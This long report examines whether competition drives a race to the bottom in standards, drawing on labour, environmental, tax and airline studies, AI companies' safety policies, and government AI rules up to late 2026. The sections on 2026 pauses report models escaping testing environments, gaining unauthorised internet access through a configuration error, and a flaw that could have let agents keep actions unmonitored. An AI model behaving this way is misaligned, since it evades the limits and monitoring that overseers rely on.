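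*A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011), the working-paper version, covers 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002 and gives a fuller account of the estimates. Its measure of labour standards is an index based on 37 kinds of violation of workers' collective rights, such as limits on striking. The average score in the sample is 25.7, while scores in rich countries reach 76.5. When each rival is weighted by the size of its economy, *ρ* is 0.41, so a typical fall of 2.4 points in rivals' standards would lower a country's own score by about 1 point, or 3.8 per cent of the average.

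Governments seem to have competed more by ignoring violations than by repealing laws. With the same weights, Davies and Vadlamannati found a clear response in labor practices but not in labor laws. They also found that countries that had ratified two international conventions on union rights had better laws but worse practices. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, studying a later period, likewise found that ratifying one of the two, on freedom of association, was associated with weaker union rights in practice. Governments may have ratified the conventions because critics were already complaining about their conduct. Still, judging these countries by their laws alone would have overstated how well their labor standards were holding up.

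Davies and Vadlamannati's case for a race to the bottom has two weak points. First, they did not test whether countries follow cuts more than increases. They found that countries' standards move together, saw that average standards were falling, and inferred that countries were following one another down. Second, the result depends on how the equation treats time. When they replaced a steady time trend with a separate adjustment for every year, *ρ* changed from 0.41 to −5.8. Taken literally, this would mean that countries respond to a change in their rivals' standards with a change several times as large in the opposite direction. They argue, reasonably, that this is an artifact: each country is left out of its own rivals' average, so a country with high standards always faces a slightly lower average than a country with low ones, and the yearly adjustment leaves little other variation to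 measure. Still, a result that can change sign this way needs support from a different method.

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi supplied one, and the result disappeared. They looked at competition for export markets, where Davies and Vadlamannati had been interested in competition for investment, and counted two countries as close rivals if they sold similar goods. Cambodia should care much more about China's labor practices than China does about Cambodia's, so they also gave more weight to bigger exporters. Most importantly, they kept only the cases in which rivals' standards had fallen since the year before. One sample covered 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and the other covered 144 from 1994 to 2010. The estimated effect was 0.004 in the first and −0.025 in the second, and in both the margin of uncertainty was much larger than the effect. (Their weights do not add up to 1, so these figures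 are not directly comparable with 0.41.)

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also looked for a "regulatory chill", in which competition stops governments from raising standards they would otherwise have raised. If fear of rivals were holding countries back, they should improve their own standards once their rivals did. The study found no sign of this, except for a weak positive effect in one version of the test, which sorted exports into only ten broad categories. But under those categories, a country that sells cork counts as a close rival of one that sells steel.

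Union rights did get worse in many countries over these decades, while trade grew. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's results make it unlikely that competition for exports was the main reason. Their results don't settle whether the main reason was competition for factories, which more closely resembles governments competing for AI companies to build in their countries.

Economic theory doesn't settle the question either. Im and McLaren (2021) built a model in which stronger labor rights can only deter multinational companies, which should favor a race to the bottom. Yet globalization could still strengthen or weaken those rights in the model, because stronger rights also move income from the foreign company to local workers. In another version of the model, standards end up stricter than is best for the world because each country passes part of the cost on to consumers elsewhere.

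### Pollution rules in the American states

The American states are a good place to look for governments weakening rules to compete for business, because companies can move between states without leaving the country, and the states share a language, a currency and most of their law. The federal government sets many pollution rules, but the states do much of the enforcing, so a state that wants to attract industry can send fewer inspectors or impose fewer penalties without changing any law.

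Researchers agree that US states respond to one another's environmental regulation, but disagree about whether they follow stricter or laxer states. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste between 1985 and 2000. States responded both to rivals that enforced less and to rivals that enforced more, which fits a race to the top as much as a race to the bottom. An earlier study by Fredriksson and Millimet measured what manufacturers spent on reducing pollution, and found that states followed stricter neighbors but not laxer ones. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found the reverse for surface mining. States reduced enforcement when they were enforcing more than their competitors, but did not change it when they were enforcing less.

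Konisky and Woods, who had previously disagreed, then worked together on *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*. They examined 35 years of enforcement in surface mining and air pollution and found the one-sided pattern in both. In mining, it was stronger under Republican presidents. Konisky had not found the pattern for air pollution over a shorter period, but the longer record is stronger evidence, and it is probably the best evidence for rule-cutting in any of these fields.

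It is less clear which states are at risk. In his conference paper, Konisky expected states with small, slow-growing economies, mobile companies and polluting industries to give way to competitive pressure most easily. Only the size of the economy made a difference, and the evidence for that was modest. Some of the clearest responses came from states he had expected to be least vulnerable.

States can also compete by ruling out stricter standards in the future. Many have passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies to regulate more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread. Such laws do not lower existing standards, so a study that measures only cuts would miss them.

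Porter (1999), in *Trade competition and pollution standards*, asked whether emerging economies were racing to the bottom or "stuck at the bottom". A stuck country doesn't cut its standards, but it keeps them weak because its exporters compete with those of other countries whose standards are equally weak. For countries that already have strict rules, Frankel (2003), in *The Environment and Globalization*, surveyed the research and found little statistical evidence that, on average, openness to trade undermines environmental regulation.

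The American evidence is a problem for the Hobbesian remedy. The US states already had a common power above them, with courts, money and an army, and they still competed over how strictly to apply its rules. A global AI authority that wrote binding rules but left inspections to its members could expect the same competition. To prevent that, it would need its own inspectors in every country, or at least the means to check its members' inspectors.

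### Corporate tax and airline safety

The evidence for competition is clearer in corporate tax. In a 2008 paper, Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano studied 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999. They found that when other countries' headline rates fell by an average of 1 percentage point, a country lowered its own by about 0.7 points. Davies and Vadlamannati briefly review this research and mention several other studies with results in the same direction, as well as one that found countries in Latin America and Africa competed by offering companies tax holidays.

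Tax fits the theory unusually well because the rate is a single published number that affects every profitable company, and a multinational can often move its profits to a low-tax country on paper without moving a factory. Most safety rules are harder to compare and harder to avoid.

In 2021 more than 130 countries responded by agreeing on a minimum tax rate of 15 per cent for large multinationals, without creating a world tax authority. If a country taxes a company below the minimum, other countries may collect the difference, so the low-tax country gains much less by undercutting them. This lowers the reward for defecting in the earlier payoff tables, and the members enforce the agreement themselves. The United States, the strongest member, has since obtained an exemption for its own multinationals.

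When the United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, critics feared that price competition would lead airlines to spend less on maintenance and training. The economist Nancy Rose compared 35 large American carriers between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, especially among the smaller carriers. This gives the critics some support, because competition reduces profits.

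Yet the industry's accident rate went on falling after 1978. Better aircraft and air traffic control would have lowered it anyway, so the trend doesn't show that competition was harmless, only that any harm was too small to outweigh these improvements. Deregulation had left the safety rules in place, and the Federal Aviation Administration could still ground an unsafe airline. Every crash was public, and an airline with a reputation for crashing would lose passengers to its rivals, so competition gave airlines a reason to be careful as well as to save money.

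### When a large market pulls standards up

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described the opposite of a race to the bottom, which he called the California effect. California had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Its market was too large for carmakers to give up, so they built cars that met its limits, and once they had paid for the technology they had less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere. German carmakers that already sold clean cars in California could gain from strict European rules, which some of their competitors would find harder to meet.

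Sixty-five countries, 34 of them developing, voluntarily adopted exhaust limits, according to Reason's *Regulatory Races*, a short report on a 2013 article by the environmental scientist Eri Saikawa.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to the European Union in 2012 and called it the Brussels effect. A jurisdiction can set standards for companies around the world if it has a large market, competent regulators and a government that wants strict rules. It must also regulate something that can't move away, such as sales to its own consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate version for each market. For instance, after the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft offered the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Companies that have accepted the cost of a strict standard may then ask their own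 governments to impose it on local competitors.

The condition about movement explains much of the difference between the two patterns. A company can escape rules about how it produces things, which include most rules on union rights and factory pollution, by producing them elsewhere. Exhaust limits are rules about what a company sells, and it can escape those only by giving up the customers in that market.

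Rules can also converge between the extremes. *The Race to the Middle* (Magnuson 2015) identifies several forces that draw American states towards mainstream regulation. Companies ask for rules they already know, compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them, and a state with ordinary rules is less likely to provoke federal intervention.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

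Some parts of AI development move easily between countries. Researchers can emigrate, finished models can be sent as files, and a company can serve customers in one country from computers in another. Data centers, however, need land, permits and a lot of electricity, and they stay where they are built. A developer can therefore credibly threaten to build its next data center elsewhere, but can hardly threaten to move its existing ones. Most companies also have fewer alternative locations than it appears, because export controls limit where the most advanced chips may be sent. This suggests that the pressure on governments to cut rules will be strongest while they are competing for new construction.

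The concentration of the AI industry could make governments more or less likely to lower their standards. Only a few companies develop the most capable systems, so losing one would hurt a country far more than losing a clothing factory, and each can press its government harder. But those companies are mainly in two very large economies, and in Konisky's results small economies were, if anything, more likely to give way. Concentration also makes the labor studies a poor guide to what the two leading countries will do, because an average over more than a hundred countries could easily be close to zero even if two of them were matching every cut in each other's standards.

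Airline passengers hear about crashes, and regulators can measure a finished car's exhaust, but a company that buys access to an AI model usually can't tell how carefully the developer tested it, and many of the people a failure would harm are not customers. Independent tests and public incident reports could make safety easier to see, which would give developers some of the airlines' reasons to be careful. The Brussels effect is more limited for AI than for cars, because some of the worst risks arise before there is anything to sell. A regulator in Brussels can keep a dangerous product out of the European market, but that power doesn't extend to a system that a foreign laboratory uses only internally or that a foreign army never sells. Developers can also easily vary software by location, offering a more cautious version in Europe and another elsewhere.

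These fields differ most from AI in what the winner gains. A state that attracts a factory by neglecting pollution gets some jobs and tax revenue, and its neighbors can compete for the next factory. An airline that skimps on maintenance saves a little money for a while. In formal models, AI races are most dangerous when the first to arrive takes nearly everything and keeps it, and none of these studies covers a contest like that. The mostly small effects they found are a reasonable guide to how governments will compete for AI offices, data centers and tax revenue, but a poor one to what a government would do if it believed that the first country to build superintelligence would stay ahead for good.

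## How AI companies have treated safety under competition

None of those fields offered the winner a permanent prize. AI companies may be competing for one, so their conduct is the most direct evidence of corner-cutting. A case supports the premise only if a company lowered a standard because of a rival, rather than for its own reasons.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. They publish their policies and announce their pauses but don't announce the tests they skip, so the public record probably understates how often they skip safety work. A company that lowers a standard also has a reason to blame a rival, because that sounds better than blaming the cost. A few such cases can show that competition sometimes weakens safety, or that companies sometimes hold back despite it, but they can't show which is more common.

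### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

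Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

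This is close to the race-to-the-bottom argument, but Anthropic adds that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was preparing for the possibility of careless rivals. Hobbes would have called this diffidence, meaning distrust of others, and in an assurance game it is enough to start a race that nobody wants.

The new policy replaces the general promise with three conditional ones:

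| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it can |
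| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the table, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, or safeguards that Anthropic cannot assess, which is when a race would do the most damage.

Promising to match careful competitors is how a player should behave in an assurance game, but Anthropic's promise is hard to trigger because it applies only if all of them are careful. If Anthropic had four close competitors, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all four were careful would be only 41 per cent. Anthropic would then need strong evidence about each one, which outside inspection could provide.

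Anthropic might have made some of the change even without rivals. It writes that it had found fixed lists of required controls "overly rigid", and that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. An Anthropic employee who had pushed for the new version argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was always free to revise its policy, and that it had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He concedes that people had easily got the impression that the policy was a binding promise. One of them, in a comment on that piece on the forum LessWrong, writes that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

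In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the claim that competition made Anthropic retreat is oversimplified but not wrong. That seems about right. Anthropic acknowledges that competition contributed to its weaker promise. But the company also committed to maintaining or improving its existing protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, so the case does not show that competition weakened the safeguards themselves.

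### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had announced a policy in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

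If "more protective" means more protective than the rival's, the clause limits how far a race could go. Suppose OpenAI and a rival both have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and the rival drops to 4. OpenAI could then drop to 5 but not to 3. Two companies that both kept to this clause could not start a race with each other, because neither could go below the other first. Both could still follow a third company down. None of the four conditions requires OpenAI to return to 8 if the rival improves, so the clause allows the one-sided pattern that Woods found in American states' enforcement of surface-mining rules.

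The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous system is available, each additional one may add little to the total. Each company could truthfully say that its own contribution was small, even as the total grew.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. However, the clause only permits adjustments and does not require them. OpenAI has said in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements, that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework. It has also promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should hear about one if OpenAI keeps both commitments.

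OpenAI has significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023, according to reports mentioned in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that at about the same time the company began to rely more on automated tests to speed up product development. Automated tests may do the same work much faster than people, so a shorter review isn't necessarily a worse one. To show that OpenAI lowered its safety standards, one would need evidence that the shorter reviews miss dangers the longer ones caught.

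A better example comes from *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), in which the Chinese technology site ifanr summarizes a TIME cover story. OpenAI admitted that it had a tool for monitoring its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble but had not turned it on. Its models then escaped the restrictions placed on them. OpenAI said it had underestimated how capable they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told TIME that the company had fallen behind where it wanted to be in both products and research. A company in that position may well be in a hurry, but OpenAI blamed a misjudgment that a company with no rivals could also have made.

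### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its testing environment, Heath (2026) reported on August 18 in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Under the race-to-the-bottom argument, a company under competitive pressure would not do this. OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue at the time. ifanr, again drawing on TIME, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion.

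OpenAI had resumed training by September, but paused it a second time that month because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, said that their earlier pilot review had found new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), notes that the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

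OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards for staying within its authority and telling users clearly what it had done. Liang (2026), in the Chinese article *你放假，AI在进化*, reports that some investment bank analysts thought shelving Astra made business sense. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion and had large corporate customers, who could sue or leave if an agent leaked their data. It also released another model it could sell them, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said nearly matched Astra at coding and using computers for a fifth of the price.

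These cases show that a company can stop without an authority forcing it to, even when it is behind. But both training pauses followed incidents that had already embarrassed OpenAI, and an unreliable agent would mainly have harmed its developer's own customers. Airlines have the same kind of reason to avoid crashes. A company has much less reason to hold back when the danger is still hypothetical, or when it would fall on people who aren't its customers.

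Rivals do not seem to have gained much from the pauses. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. Siegler pointed out that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down, though a White House plan to vet new models might have the same effect. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, three days before OpenAI resumed training, but it probably did not develop the model in response to a pause that had begun about a week earlier.

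By October OpenAI was catching up. Mint reports in *The AI price war is heating up* that businesses had realized they did not need the most advanced models for most tasks, and that some customers had objected to the guardrails on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The complaints about guardrails are direct evidence of commercial pressure against safety measures. The move to cheaper models weakens that pressure, because a company loses less by delaying its most powerful system if most customers want a cheaper one. However, the 11-day pause in September was too short to show what would happen to a company that stopped for six months.

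Anthropic's delay is a better test because no incident prompted it. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next major model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Sambad English adds in *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* that Anthropic had postponed the general release of some advanced models and would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied by January.

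The delay was easier for Anthropic than it would have been for most AI companies. Anthropic had released two new models on November 9, and its smaller research projects continued during the delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on November 19, so it already had investors' money when it announced the delay. Amodei described six weeks as substantial when only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it was giving up nearly half its lead. That fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader gives up some of its lead for safety, and the first promise in Anthropic's new policy.

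### Following a rival upward

Companies that respond to one another can also raise their standards together, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how hiring can contribute to this. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". His account of hiring is plausible, but he runs Anthropic and so has a strong reason to believe it.

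The clearest case began in September 2026 with Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the summer's security incidents could have been catastrophic with more capable systems. He wanted companies to keep training but slow down enough for safety work to keep up. AI company employees had raised the idea before the chief executives did, in a July letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei's essay links to.

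Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies. Altman replied that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same", International Business Times reported in *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's essay.

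Anthropic and OpenAI have had trouble keeping their promise about outside evaluators. By mid-October six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and access to its internal systems. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (CNA) reports that they could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared losing trade secrets. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises both companies for the commitment but concludes that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised.

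Trade secrets matter only to a company that has competitors, so fear of rivals limited even this step. Still, after one company raised its standard, its main competitor promised within days to match it, although nobody had authority over either company. The experiments on racing had found signs of the same kind of reciprocity.

There are also less flattering explanations. Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares when Amodei published the essay, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists a marketing ploy among the ways people read it. Other critics called the companies' informal agreement a cartel. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. An agreement among competitors to limit progress may look much like an agreement to limit output. But a government that grants an exemption from competition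 law does far less than Hobbes's sovereign would.

### What companies would accept together

The best evidence of a race to the bottom would be a gap between the safety measures a company takes alone and those it would accept if every company had to take them. Anthropic has published two examples of such a gap.

The first is in its February policy, which lists the company's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could help well-equipped teams create new biological weapons, Anthropic says it will extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry have safeguards strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse a model. It says of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

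The second gap concerns how long a company waits before using a newly trained model to help build a more powerful one. In November Anthropic said it would experiment with waiting 14 days so that researchers could examine the new model first. Amodei proposed that the law should require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long.

Both gaps are what we would expect if the argument is right, and they are stronger evidence for it than a general complaint about competition. But a company can recommend a strict rule while expecting that nobody will adopt it. It may also gain from a rule that its rivals would find harder to follow, as German carmakers could from strict exhaust limits. The 14-day wait is also only an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen it.

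Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, because its benefits are great, and because he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on what a competitor does. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would help settle how much rivals matter. If Amodei would not favor such a pause, rivalry is not what keeps Anthropic from stopping, though it may still keep the company from slowing down.

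Most of this pressure has come from other American companies, which a federal law could restrain. Competition from China mainly limits how far the American companies are willing to slow down. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in the Indian Express, reports Amodei's view that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. American companies could delay that long without any agreement with China. But Amodei also writes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, and that would use up the whole lead. Unless export controls widened the gap, a delay that long would require China to slow down too.

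## How governments have changed AI rules under competition

Only governments could negotiate a slowdown that included China, and most of them say they are competing in AI. How much the competition tempts them to cut rules depends partly on whether they want a few more data centers or expect the first superintelligence to determine who runs the world.

### What governments say they want

President Trump told reporters on November 20, 2026, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the same day that the United States had to stay ahead. American companies had already been telling the government much the same. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party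 "determined to overtake us by 2030".

The United States has been less consistent. In the week of Trump's remark, the government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent expected no change in the policy on Nvidia's exports, which allows some chip sales to China. Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips, and pointed out that China would make its own if it could not buy American ones. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a cabinet divided between the more hawkish Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who favors selling chips. Part of the government evidently cares more about market share than about a decisive victory.

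China's published plans focus more on using AI than on being first to superintelligence. A 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and the "AI Plus" plan of 2025 set targets for how widely people and industries should use AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is also courting other countries with open-source AI. Giving models away makes much more sense for a country that is slightly behind and wants customers and allies than for one seeking an exclusive lead. None of this rules out a secret project with a different aim.

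The European Union (EU) also says it wants Europe to be a global leader in AI. Abiri cites the European Commission's plan of April 2025, which promises this and stresses competitiveness. But Europe has few companies that build the most capable models, so in practice it is competing mostly for investment. States therefore do compete over AI, as the first premise of the race-to-the-bottom argument holds. But only the American government regularly describes the kind of prize that makes races so dangerous in formal models.

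### Whether talk of a race can create one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. Leaders who believe they are in a race may neglect safety and avoid talking to their rivals, and rivals who hear such talk may start racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh repeated the objection in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which challenges the story of a race between the United States and China.

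The assurance game shows how this could happen. With the payoffs given earlier, a state that sees a 60 per cent chance of its rival developing AI safely expects 2.8 from safe development and 2.6 from unsafe development, so it chooses safety. If a few belligerent speeches lower its estimate to 40 per cent, the figures become 2.2 and 2.4, and it starts to race. Its rival then has good reason to race too, although only their expectations of each other have changed. In a prisoner's dilemma the speeches would make no difference, because both states would race anyway. The objection therefore works only if each state would prefer to hold back when the other does.

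By 2026 the rivalry involved actions as well as rhetoric. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Bessent attributed China's small orders of Nvidia's H200 chips to the country's efforts to develop competing ones. If American officials stopped using the word "race", Chinese officials would still see the export controls. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning is more convincing as an account of how such a rivalry gets worse than as a reason to think it is imaginary.

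Abiri argues that the phrase "arms race" supports a "Regulation Sacrifice" in arguments about regulation, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He leaves open whether the phrase is a good description.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

The table lists some of the main changes and attempted changes. "Looser" includes successful efforts to weaken a rule before it became law.

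| Date | Government | Change | Direction | Stated reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | China | Rules for public generative AI services take effect | Stricter | To balance development with security |
| October 2023 | United States | President Biden orders developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests | Stricter | National security and public safety |
| November 2023 | France and Germany | They push for weaker duties on foundation models in the EU's draft AI Act | Looser | Competitiveness |
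| August 2024 | EU | The AI Act enters into force, with duties starting in stages | Stricter | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| January 2025 | United States | Trump revokes Biden's order | Looser | American leadership in AI |
| July 2025 | United States | The Senate removes a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a bill the House had passed | Failed attempt to loosen | Supporters of the ban cited China |
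| September 2025 | California | A new law makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Stricter | To protect the public while the industry grows |
| December 2025 | United States | Trump orders federal officials to challenge state AI laws | Looser | A single light national policy would help the country win |
| December 2025 | New York | The governor signs the RAISE Act on frontier models, effective January 2027 | Stricter | To set safety standards while the federal government lagged |
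| July 2026 | China | Rules for human-like AI services take effect | Stricter | To protect users, especially minors |
| By July 2026 | Illinois | A law on frontier AI introduces audits | Stricter | Safety of frontier models |
| July 2026 | EU | The Digital Omnibus postpones duties for high-risk systems | Delayed | Unfinished technical standards and costs to business |
| August 2026 | EU | The Commission gains powers to enforce duties on general-purpose models | Stricter | The AI Act's original timetable |
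| September 2026 | United States | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary | To police AI without stifling it |
| December 2026 | EU | Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material start | Stricter | To prevent abuse |

Nine of the fifteen entries are stricter, which makes a general collapse of AI regulation hard to believe. But this count doesn't measure how safe the rules are, because a national government loosening its rules can matter more than several state laws.

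The Omnibus is the clearest example of a delay. Under the original AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff and banks use to judge borrowers, would have begun in August 2026. Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products would have begun in August 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The Omnibus also added the bans on abusive imagery.

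A week after the Omnibus entered into force, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. The EU therefore tightened control over the companies most often accused of racing, while giving the banks and employers that use AI more time to comply.

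The White House Accord has no such penalties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. It does not loosen federal rules, because federal law did not already require these measures. Even without penalties, the accord could help in an assurance game if each company could see what the auditors found at the others.

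Illinois has written audits into law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). WXXI News reported in October that New York's RAISE Act would require developers to register from November. In China, rules on human-like services led large companies to withdraw products, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026). A government that thought any restriction might make it lose the race would be unlikely to adopt such rules, though chatbots that imitate a friend probably contribute little to military power.

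### Whether governments followed one another down

The usual statistical test for a race to the bottom requires more governments and more years of data than are available for AI rules, but the order of events provides some evidence.

France and Germany pushed to weaken the duties in November 2023, when both main rivals had just tightened their own rules. China's rules on generative AI had taken effect three months earlier, and Biden's order had come less than three weeks earlier. France and Germany cited competitiveness, and each had a young AI company, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, that it hoped would compete with American companies. They may well have wanted to weaken the duties whatever other governments did.

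American federal policy does not follow China's rules either. China added requirements in 2023 and 2026, and Trump revoked Biden's order on AI between the two. If he had been matching lax Chinese rules, stricter ones should have made him more willing to regulate. His officials were responding to how capable they thought Chinese AI was. Fear of a rival's capabilities can lead a country to lower its standards even while the rival raises its own, so looking only for matching cuts will miss this effect.

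The EU's Omnibus fits the idea of a race better, because it came after the American retreat. Chatham House, the London research institute, attributes Europe's move from safety towards competitiveness to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth. Only the anxiety about growth clearly fits the usual account of why governments cut rules. Pressure from industry is lobbying, and fear of an American backlash is closer to a response to coercion. Abiri reports that the Trump administration has pressed allies to deregulate. The unfinished technical standards would have been a problem even if Washington had kept all of Biden's rules. Competition probably contributed to the delay, but nothing in the record shows that it was the main cause.

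Britain may be the best example of a country that held back from new AI rules without cutting existing ones. Its new government promised to regulate AI, but according to Chatham House it has focused on attracting American investment and creating a business environment closer to America's. The institute also finds that many countries outside the two AI leaders are less willing to adopt strict rules because they worry about losing access to the technology. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written for Just Security while the AI Act was still a draft, calls caution about regulating rational for small jurisdictions, which have to accept the rules that larger ones make.

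State laws in America have moved the other way. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said the state's RAISE Act built on California's law. The act made New York's rules stricter than before, but its final version has lower fines than the one the legislature first passed. This resembles the race to the middle that Magnuson described among American states. The act applies to developers whose models people use in New York, wherever their offices are, so a company can escape it only by giving up its customers there, as with California's limits on car exhaust.

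### Arbitrage and capture

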